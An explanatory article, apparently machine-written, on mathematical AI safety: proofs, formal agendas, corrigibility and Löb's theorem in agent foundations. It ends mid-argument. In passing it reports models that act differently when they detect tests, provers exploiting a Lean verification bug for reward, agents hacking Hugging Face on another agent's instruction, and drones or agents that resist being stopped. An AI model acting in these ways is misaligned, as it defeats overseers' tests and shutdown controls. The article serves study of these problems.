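# Mathematics in AI safety: the case for it, the formal research agendas, and the dispute over rigour

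## What a mathematical result can say about an AI system

Mathematical AI safety is the branch of AI safety research that uses exact definitions and proofs. It aims to show that an AI system will stay under human control and do what people intend, or to find out why it might not. It borrows from logic, probability, game theory, geometry and the theory of learning. Its researchers most want a guarantee, which is a proved statement that some property holds whenever a list of assumptions holds. In most other safety research, people experiment by training a system, testing it and changing it. Some researchers argue that controlling advanced AI will require new mathematics. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that recruits mathematicians to the field, Lionel Levine (2026) calls preventing AI harms partly a mathematical problem, and leaves the questions of what AI ought to do, and who decides, to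 philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

### Training, agents and alignment

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers (up to trillions), called weights. The function is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, adds a second list $b$, and passes each entry through a fixed curve $\sigma$, so that $x$ becomes $\sigma(Wx+b)$. Without the curve, the whole chain would reduce to one multiplication and one addition, however many layers it had.

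To train the network, developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. They then lower it by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\nabla L(w)$ is the slope of the loss at the current weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Take a single weight with loss $(w-3)^2$ and start at $w=0$. The slope there is $-6$, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The slope is now $-4.8$, so the next step moves the weight to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A language model has billions of weights, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word (or word fragment) that came next in a text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

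The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the result, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Its developers know the loss and the update rule exactly and can read every weight, but they have no short description of the function the network computes. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data but give different answers on other inputs.

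An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, in pursuit of a goal. A language model that only answers questions is barely an agent. Developers turn it into one by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser and other tools, and lets it plan and act over many steps. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far. A world model is a description of how the environment responds to actions, which either the agent holds or people write. Levine shows why the world model matters with the example of a drone that delivers pizza. The drone's goal is harmless, but if its map marks a highway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

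Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and governments, applies the term to behaviour, goals and values. It adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour, which can at least be observed.

### Probability, expected utility and proof

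A short calculation about the drone introduces most of the mathematics that the field takes for granted. A probability distribution gives each possibility a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to 1. Suppose the drone's software gives 0.9 to "the map is right" and 0.1 to "this address is a highway". Its microphone then picks up heavy traffic, which has probability 0.1 if the address is a house and 0.9 if it is a highway. The software revises its numbers using Bayes's rule, multiplying each old probability by the probability of the observation under that possibility and then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Both products are 0.09, so each possibility now has probability one half.

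Each outcome has a value, or utility: 10 for a delivered pizza, −50 for a landing on the highway, and 0 for turning back. The expected utility of an action is the average of these values, weighted by probability. Before the drone listens, landing has an expected utility of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. If it hears traffic, that falls to −20, so turning back, at 0, is better. The policy "land if it is quiet, otherwise turn back" has an expected utility of 7.6, against 4 for always landing. An ideal agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Real agents cannot calculate this exactly when the world has billions of possible states, so a theorem that assumes exact calculation describes an ideal that actual systems at best approximate.

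A formal proof is a sequence of statements in an exact language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A proof assistant is software that checks every step. In Lean, the proof assistant that matters most here, a component called the kernel does the checking. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements from Google DeepMind and others, counts a solution as correct if and only if the kernel accepts its proof and the proof uses no forbidden axioms. One forbidden axiom is `sorry`, which Lean users write to mark a gap in a proof. Formal verification uses computer-checked proofs to show that a machine or program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do.

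### Four kinds of result

Work in this field yields definitions, theorems, impossibility theorems and measurements, and each supports a different sort of claim about an AI system.

A definition sets what a word means, so it can miss what people cared about even though it cannot be false. Levine describes a company that wants its content recommender to benefit users but never defines "benefit" and measures success by the time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well. Time on the platform is an exact quantity, but a theorem about it would not by itself show that users benefit.

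A theorem connects assumptions to a conclusion. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one of the best known, about choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It has four assumptions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never run in a circle. Small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals. And mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. An agent that meets all four behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$: it weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

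$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ runs over the outcomes. There is an argument for expecting the assumptions to hold, at least roughly: an agent with circular preferences will pay for each swap around the circle and end up poorer, so competition may weed such agents out. Whether a particular trained network satisfies them is a question about that network, and the theorem leaves it open.

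An impossibility theorem proves that no method can do a certain task under certain assumptions. Suppose the drone lands on the highway. It may have been delivering a pizza with a bad map, or trying to block traffic with a good one, and its behaviour fits both explanations. Levine cites a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone, even in principle. It is easy to read too much into such results. This one doesn't rule out recovering both with an added assumption, and for certain agents, behaviour does reveal the world model if the goal is already known.

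Measuring existing AI systems can produce numbers that no theorem could, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes about half the time. Levine reports that on a set of software tasks the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about sixteen hours by May 2026. Measurements also rest on assumptions, mostly statistical ones. If a system passes 1,000 tests picked at random, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of cases picked the same way, but this limit doesn't apply to cases that somebody picks on purpose. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the example of Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, who defeated superhuman Go programs by exploiting their failure to detect when a ring-shaped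 group of their own stones is about to be captured.

A further problem is that some recent models can tell when they are being tested and act differently. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it no longer considered its own tests reliable evidence of alignment.

Claims about real networks often need both a theorem and a measurement. For example, researchers have trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, and found that the networks do it with sines and cosines. Researchers can prove that this method gives the right sums, but they had to examine the networks' internals to learn that the networks use it.

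### A correct proof of the wrong inequality

Levine also sketches a tool that proves inequalities. Given some hypotheses and a proposed inequality, it must return either a proof that a computer can check or the answer "unknown". Similar tools exist. *IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with exact algebra and checks the finished proofs in Lean. The system has been used to strengthen a conjecture about matrices in dimensions four and five. The check is a safeguard because Lean rejects invalid proofs, and it works without any understanding of the network.

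Suppose an engineer wants to show that a program never overspends. She gives the tool the inequality

$$\text{budget} - \text{spending} \ge 0,$$

and declares both quantities to be natural numbers, that is, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The tool returns a proof at once and Lean accepts it. Unfortunately, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. Lean's *Natural numbers*, a page of its documentation, includes the example 5 − 10 = 0. With a budget of 5 and spending of 10, the inequality therefore reads 0 ≥ 0, which is true. It is true of every program, including one that spends without limit. What she meant was "spending ≤ budget", a much stronger statement, and nobody has proved it.

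Other slips are harder to spot. A mathematician may need to know that $a^2+b^2 \ge 2ab$ for all real numbers, with equality only when $a=b$, because the next step of an argument requires a unique best solution. If the formal version drops the clause about equality, the tool can prove it, but the result doesn't establish the uniqueness that the next step needs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this kind of omission in a published test problem. They checked five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, some 10,000 statements, and their software raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of the warnings, it could certify the defect mechanically, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. The sets overlap, so the counts don't give an error rate, but the defects are clearly not rare. The maintainers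 of *Formal Conjectures*, who have experts review every statement, have still had to fix 291 that failed to capture the intended mathematics.

Sometimes the error is in the original statement of the problem. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, commented in Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and the AI had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question in the later sources.

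*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) presents an automated method for catching such mismatches, which compares what follows from the formal statement with what ought to follow from the original sentence. On the paper's own test set, the method caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the sound ones. However, a conclusion that Lean can prove without any premise follows from every premise, so any two proved theorems imply each other, even when one is weaker than the other. The comparison therefore has to rely on which implications a search can settle within 30 seconds, and someone who knows what the original sentence meant still has to read the formal statement.

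It helps to do that reading early. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*, so nobody had tailored the statement to the new result.

Engineers call the two tasks verification and validation. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* defines verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" Lean handled the engineer's verification, but her mistake was in validation, so a better prover would only have proved the same useless theorem sooner.

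Verifying a proof also relies on assumptions. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace to this bug at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

### Seven formal agendas

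A formal agenda is a research programme that states a safety problem in mathematical definitions and seeks theorems or algorithms about it. The seven agendas below differ first in what they study. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a world model, a specification and a verifier that connects the two to the AI system, which makes writing down the right statement a central engineering problem. Singular learning theory needs no safety specification and studies the weights that training produces.

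| Agenda | Leading figures | What it studies | What it hopes to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Garrabrant and others linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Agents that reason about themselves, about other programs and about unproved statements | That such agents can trust their reasoning and cooperate without contradiction |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy | Agents that learn in environments they do not fully know | Limits on regret, the amount by which an agent earns less than the best policy would |
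| What capable agents must represent | Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt; John Wentworth and David Lorell | The world models and concepts behind competent behaviour | That capable agents need accurate world models, in concepts people can translate |
| Singular learning theory | Sumio Watanabe for the theory; Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland for its use in safety | The geometry of the weights that give a low loss | Which of the many solutions that fit the data training will find |
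| Heuristic arguments | The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded | Structured estimates of what a network will do | That such estimates can predict behaviour, rare failures included, without a full proof |
| Debate | Geoffrey Irving | Two AI systems that argue opposite sides before a weaker judge | That honest argument wins, so that the judge reaches the right answer |
| Guaranteed safe AI | David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors | An AI system together with a world model, a specification and a verifier | That the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or fails with at most a known probability |

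## Why some researchers say control needs new mathematics

Much of the case for these agendas comes down to four premises, although few people state all four together:

1. Testing finds failures, but it cannot show that none remain.
2. An AI system more capable than its overseers may allow them no second attempt.
3. Key notions, such as goal, belief and correction, lack definitions good enough to build on.
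4. Mathematics has supplied such definitions before.

Some people conclude that mathematics would help keep advanced AI under control. Others conclude that controlling it requires new mathematics, a claim that is harder to establish.

### Tests and the failures they miss

A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A system that reads whole documents has vastly more. Algebra can prove in one line that $a^2+b^2\ge 2ab$ for every pair of real numbers, without testing any of them. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit that wants any AI far more capable than people to be "safe by design", says testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important kinds of failure are absent.

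*MIRI's Approach* (2015), by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a 2002 experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell looked for a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects designs. One resulting design had no capacitors, which human designers regard as essential. It used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would never have revealed that the search could produce such a design.

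Levine describes a similar surprise in a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. They could not have distinguished the goal of collecting the coin from the goal of moving right by running any number of further tests with the coin in its usual place.

Both examples support the premise, but they are a weaker argument for proof than they seem. A theorem about the simulated board would not have covered the radio signal either, because a proof covers only what its assumptions describe. Soares himself concluded that engineers need both test data and an understanding of how the search works and why it should find only acceptable designs.

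### Whether anyone gets a second attempt

Engineers usually accept imperfect tests because they can study a failure and change the design. Soares thought trial and error too risky for an agent smarter than its designers, because such an agent might resist being switched off or altered. He wanted unusually high confidence in the agent before anyone tried it in the real world.

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's essay, asked why developers should leave safety testing so late. He suggested that they start with a hundred childlike AIs, keep the safest designs, and repeat this as the systems grew more intelligent. This gives developers many attempts before the dangerous one if good behaviour carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. But a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to gain from behaving badly would pass every early round of testing.

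So far, people have been able to try again after failing to control an AI. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them the goal. Investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning about how to carry out the hack. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so the next investigation may be harder.

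A commenter in the forum thread *the rocket alignment problem part 2* objects that, to their knowledge, nothing has ever had to be perfect the first time. That is a good reason to ask for strong evidence that superhuman AI would be an exception, but it doesn't show that we will be able to recover from mistakes with it. The premise is only that there *may* be no second attempt, and even a modest chance of that would justify a lot of preparation.

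### Missing definitions

Levine uses a thermostat to show how hard it is to define a goal. If a thermostat is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it turns on the cooling whenever the temperature drops, so the room gets even colder. The thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature only as long as the equipment around it stays the same. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have some property the thermostat lacks, and a definition of a goal should specify that property.

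There are at least two candidate definitions of a goal. In economics, a goal is a utility function, like the pizza drone's. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, it is a probability distribution $g$ over the observations that the agent prefers, and the agent acts to keep its average surprise, $-\log g(x)$, low. Suppose an animal's $g$ gives 0.99 to being warm and 0.01 to being cold. Its surprise is 0.01 when warm and 4.6 when cold, so it looks for shelter. Setting the utility equal to $\log g(x)$ turns this part of the theory into ordinary expected utility. But in active inference the agent also favours actions that it expects to learn from, so two agents with the same preferences can act differently depending on which definition their designers chose.

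Getting the drone to accept correction is no easier. Suppose it gets 10 for a delivery and 0 if its operator presses a stop button. Its expected utility is then higher if it keeps the operator away from the button. If being stopped is also worth 10, the drone has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the button working. If being stopped is worth more than a delivery, the drone will try to get itself stopped. People want a drone that leaves the decision to the operator, and no value assigned to being stopped produces one.

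Soares looked for gaps of this kind by asking what researchers could not solve even if the problem were much simpler. In one example, a computer the size of Jupiter is connected to robotic factories and has one goal, which is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The question is what program the computer should run.

With a computer that large, some tasks would be easy to program. One example is getting a high score from an indestructible box. The program could treat every piece of code up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflict with its observations, and give simpler ones more weight. It would then take the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest. (The box is indestructible because a program that could open it would probably do so and change the score.) A program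 meant to make diamond would receive no score, so it would have to look inside each hypothesis and count the diamond. But the hypotheses are just code, with nothing labelled "carbon". The program would also have to keep counting correctly after discovering that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares concluded that nobody knew how to write this program, however fast the computer.

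Soares compared this with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Deep Blue beat the world champion 46 years later, by Soares's count. It never searched the whole tree of moves, but its designers needed the idea of the tree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. In its world people have aircraft but neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Alfonso expects pilots to point a craft at the Moon and steer as they go. Beth's institute is studying an ideal cannon on a perfectly round Earth without air, and wants to know how to fire a ball so that it circles the planet for ever. She knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. But anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball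 problem easy, and her colleagues can't solve it. In the real world it takes one line. The ball stays up if gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away:

$$\frac{v^2}{R}=g, \qquad v=\sqrt{gR}\approx\sqrt{9.8\times 6{,}370{,}000}\approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second},$$

where $v$ is the ball's speed, $R$ the Earth's radius and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Satellites in low orbit travel at nearly this speed, although no cannon launched them. The dialogue illustrates what it is like to lack a basic concept, but it is not evidence that AI researchers are in that position.

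Cannell thought that imagining a Jupiter-sized computer led researchers in the wrong direction. In computer graphics and machine learning, he argued, there is no right answer, only approximations that people compare by experiment, and the most interesting ones are often too complex to analyse formally. Soares replied that people could have said the same in the 1970s about expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed a mathematics of uncertain, interdependent quantities that replaced many of those rules. Soares expected a programmer from the future to be able to explain how an AI builds its picture of the world, and he asked whether Cannell instead expected to hear that the AI was just a big neural network trained for a long time.

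A programmer would say much the same today. Language models can discuss diamond, carbon and protons although nobody gave them formal definitions, so developers could build capable systems without the theory Soares wanted. His worry about safety remains, because developers who cannot reliably find the concept of diamond inside a network cannot check that the network is pursuing it.

### Where mathematicians could fit in

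Levine sets mathematicians three aims. An AI is *legible* to the extent that people can understand how it represents concepts internally. It is *steerable* if simple interventions while it runs change its behaviour predictably, and *cooperative* if its dealings with people and other AIs turn out well for humanity. He deliberately chose dry terms, and thinks mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure all three properties. He reports that many safety researchers feel something essential is missing from the list.

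He then divides the development of an AI system into five stages, using the tool that proves inequalities as his example. When the tool fails after release, its developers return to earlier stages, and each kind of repair requires different mathematics.

| Stage | What the developers do | What goes wrong in use | Mathematics for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Ask for a checkable proof or the answer "unknown" | The tool proves a weaker statement than the user meant | Formal specification |
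| Measure | Count the benchmark statements it proves within set limits | Short, formulaic problems raise the score, but the user needs one hard result | Scoring rules |
| Train | Show it many proofs | It fails on boundary cases, such as zero denominators, that were rare in those proofs | Design of the training distribution |
| Test | Try inequalities withheld from training | The test problems reuse the same forms and substitutions as the training problems | Construction of adversarial tests |
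| Deploy | Let mathematicians use it | All of these failures come to light | |

None of this work depends on there being only one attempt. The tool's makers can repair it whenever it fails.

### The example of cryptography

Soares named several cases in which mathematicians made a vague notion exact, including Andrey Kolmogorov's work on probability and the theory of computation that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed before modern computers existed. He picked these successes in hindsight, so they show that such attempts can succeed but not how often they do.

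RESI's main example is cryptography, the field of two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Goldwasser won the Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The third founder, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute. The founders say that people used to invent ciphers ad hoc, break them and patch them, and that modern cryptography began when researchers defined security and built schemes that met the definition under explicit assumptions.

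One standard definition takes the form of a game. An attacker chooses two messages, a referee tosses a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power,

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le \tfrac12+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. In public-key encryption anybody can encrypt a message. If the same message always gave the same result, the attacker could encrypt both messages, compare them with the referee's and win every time. A secure scheme must therefore use fresh randomness. To prove a scheme secure, cryptographers assume that some problem, such as factoring large numbers, is too hard to solve in practice. They then show how to turn any successful attacker into a method for solving it.

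Such a proof is useful for AI safety because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of, including attacks by someone cleverer than the designer. RESI also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions into larger systems.

The analogy with cryptography is weaker when it comes to defining the goal. Secrecy is fairly easy to define, because it means that an attacker learns nothing about the message. Human intentions have no agreed formal definition, and they conflict and change. A similar game to test whether an AI system does what its users intend would need a referee who could recognise this in every case. Cryptographers also build their schemes piece by piece, whereas AI developers train networks that they do not understand. The analogy works better for narrow requirements, such as preventing an AI system from reading a password or altering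 its own logs.

The assumptions can also fail. RESI points out that the inventions of modern cryptography have withstood decades of attack. In December 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a hardness assumption failed. In AI safety, the system that people want to contain might itself find such a flaw.

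### Alignment as generalization

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) try to do without a single formula for what people intend. In *Alignment via Generalization*, they define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for learning.

Their main example is a self-driving system that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that one situation in 10,000 is a hazard. System A has an average loss of 0.10 in ordinary driving and 0.9 in hazards, while system B has 0.11 and 0.1. Over all situations, A averages about 0.100 and B about 0.110, so A looks better even though it is far more dangerous.

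Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would split the intention into many requirements. Each has its own loss $\ell$, its own distribution $\mathcal D$ of situations, and a threshold $\tau$ that the average loss must not exceed. With thresholds of 0.12 for ordinary driving and 0.2 for hazards, B meets both requirements and A fails one, and A can't make up for it with smoother driving elsewhere. If $\mathcal T$ is a probability distribution over all the requirements that matter, the aim is to find a system $h$ that makes

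$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(h,x)>\tau\,\Big]$$

small. This is the probability that $h$ violates a requirement picked at random. Developers train on some of the requirements, and alignment becomes a question of generalization: does success on those extend to requirements that the system has not encountered?

To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which the system exceeds each threshold and average the results. The *mis-alignment gap* is the average over $\mathcal T$ minus the average over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on the training requirements, since a system that fails equally on both has no gap. Their simplest theorem implies that estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 fresh examples. The theorem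 holds regardless of how the developers trained the system, as long as losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1 and the testers draw the fresh requirements independently from $\mathcal T$. A precision of 0.01 takes about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples, though a refined method needs fewer examples.

Averaging can still hide a disaster. A exceeds its hazard threshold by 0.7, or 0.49 when squared. If a system failed one requirement in a hundred that badly, the average would rise by only about 0.005. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and when success on those requirements will carry over to new ones. Their approach moves the undefined part of human intention into the choice of $\mathcal T$. That is still progress if, as they argue, people find it much easier to list many specific requirements than to write one complete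 objective.

### Engines and bridges

One objection is that engineers might build safe AI before anyone has a theory of it, as happened with earlier technologies. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824. Masons built bridges for centuries before anyone could calculate the stresses in them.

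These cases, like neural networks, show that people can build useful machines without a theory. But boilers exploded and bridges fell, and engineers learned from those failures. RESI describes early aviation as "fly-fix-fly" until designers could model phenomena such as turbulence well enough to design against them. That method works only if people survive each failure and can act on it. The objection therefore succeeds if AI failures stay small enough to learn from, and the disagreement is about whether they will.

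Theory may not be the only thing missing. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a forum essay, describes people in 1400 who want to travel to the Moon. They lack the chemistry, materials science and precision engineering as well as the mathematics, and the essay concludes that engineering work on alignment is as reasonable as theory. Theory can also arrive too late. RESI answers the question of whether its approach is fast enough with "It has to be", and adds that partial results can inform current systems along the way.

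### Helpful or necessary

One can believe that mathematics would help simply because tests miss failures or important notions lack definitions, and mathematics can supply some of what is missing. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) is similarly cautious, writing that scientific world models combined with proofs "may be the answer". In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Jacob Tsimerman (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling mathematics "critical" to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's theoretical foundation. But his claim is about understanding, and control might be possible with less of it.

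Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He joined OpenAI's safety team and then co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems with no known answer. This is a good reason to recruit mathematicians, though it would also apply to theoretical physicists.

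The claim that mathematics is necessary also requires the premise about second attempts, because otherwise developers could learn by trial and error. And it requires a fifth premise, that no other method can give enough confidence. Critics reject this premise, and it is hard to establish because it covers methods that nobody has tried. Yudkowsky's Beth comes close to asserting it. She puts the present chance of reaching the Moon at about zero and wants mathematics to raise it, while accepting that no theorem can make a real rocket certain to arrive.

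Past successes of mathematics give hope that researchers can produce what is needed, but they don't show that mathematics is necessary. If it were necessary and nobody could produce it in time, the sensible course would be not to build the systems that need it. Levine thinks this may be the safest path until there is a sound science of AI.

Even if control does need new mathematics, AI may be able to do most of it. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman "very shortly" at what professional mathematicians now do, and doubts that inventing new theories will be an exception. Levine had an AI model write about 200 pages of open problems in one night. When he asked a second model to audit them, it found a gap in the published proof of a theorem about cooperating programs. Soares objected to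 such delegation in 2015, arguing that it is difficult to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. Proof assistants have since made it much easier to trust an AI's proofs, but people still have to judge whether its definitions match what they meant.

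## Agent foundations: self-reference and reasoning before proof

Soares's unwritten diamond program was one item on a longer list. In 2014 he and Benja Fallenstein, a colleague at MIRI, published a technical agenda that asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal its designers choose. Researchers now call this work agent foundations. The agenda split the question into four problems:

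- **Realistic world models.** How should an agent learn about a world that is larger than itself and contains it?
- **Decision theory.** What does it mean to choose the best action, when the agent's own program is one of the facts about the world?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How confident should an agent be in a mathematical statement that it has neither proved nor disproved?
- **Vingean reflection.** How can an agent trust a successor cleverer than itself, whose actions it cannot predict? The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that an author cannot write down what a much cleverer character would do.

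The agenda also covered how to specify good goals and how to keep an agent open to correction, but most of the theorems came from these four problems.

### An agent inside its own world

Ordinary decision theory treats an agent like a person playing a video game. The player sees a screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), an illustrated essay, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask what changes when the player lives inside the game. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold an exact model of that world. It can rewrite itself or build successors. Its parts may work against each other, and other agents may hold copies of its program or predict what it will do.

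The usual formula for expected utility already runs into trouble here. To value an action $a$, an agent averages the utility of each outcome $o$ using the conditional probability

$$P(o \mid a)=\frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}.$$

The pizza drone could compare landing with turning back because both were possible. But an agent that knows its own program well may be certain that it will not land. Then $P(a)=0$, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the agent has no basis for judging the action it is rejecting. Its designers could make it act at random occasionally, so that no action has probability zero. But it would then learn what happens when it lands by accident, which may differ from what happens when it lands on purpose.

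Using proofs instead of probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. An agent that tries to prove what each action would lead to, and then chooses, fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. A proof in PA is a string of symbols, and logicians can code each string as a number. "This number codes a proof of $P$" is then a statement about numbers, so PA can express it. The notation $\Box P$ stands for the PA sentence "some number codes a proof of $P$", and $\vdash P$ stands for the claim, made outside PA, that PA proves $P$.

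People who trust PA believe $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$: if PA proves something, it is true. Löb's theorem shows how little of this PA can prove about itself:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

So PA can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" only for statements it proves anyway. If $P$ is the false statement 0 = 1, then $\Box P \to P$ amounts to "PA is consistent". PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

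The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that means "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". A standard construction lets PA prove that $\psi$ is equivalent to $\Box\psi \to P$. Assume that PA proves $\Box P \to P$. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that $\psi$ is provable. Then $\Box\psi \to P$ is provable too. PA can also check the proof of $\psi$, so $\Box\psi$ is provable. Together these give a proof of $P$.
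2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box P$.
3. By assumption PA proves $\Box P \to P$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi \to P$.
4. But $\Box\psi \to P$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so PA has proved $\psi$.
5. Since PA has proved $\psi$, it can also prove $\Box\psi$. By step 3, it proves $P$.

Demski and Garrabrant use the theorem to show how an agent that reasons by proof can go wrong. The agent can take either a \$5 note or a \$10 note, and its utility is the money it takes. It knows its own program, which looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$". If it finds such a proof with $x$ larger than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

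Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5, I get 5, and if I take the \$10, I get 0". If $P$ is provable, the agent takes the \$5. Then the first half of $P$ is true because the agent gets 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true. So PA can prove $\Box P \to P$ from the program. By Löb's theorem PA proves $P$, and the agent takes the \$5 if it has enough time to search.

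Nothing in this reasoning is false. The agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the \$10, and "if" in logic does not express that. Decision theorists have proposed several other readings of "would", but none is generally accepted.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes a second difficulty when an agent wants to build or become a better agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, which build successors with the same pattern and goal, like identical tiles covering a floor.

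Suppose a parent agent acts only when its proof system $T$ proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster child agent that follows the same rule using $T$. The child is useful because it will find actions the parent wouldn't, so the parent cannot list those actions in advance and needs a general argument for approving the child.

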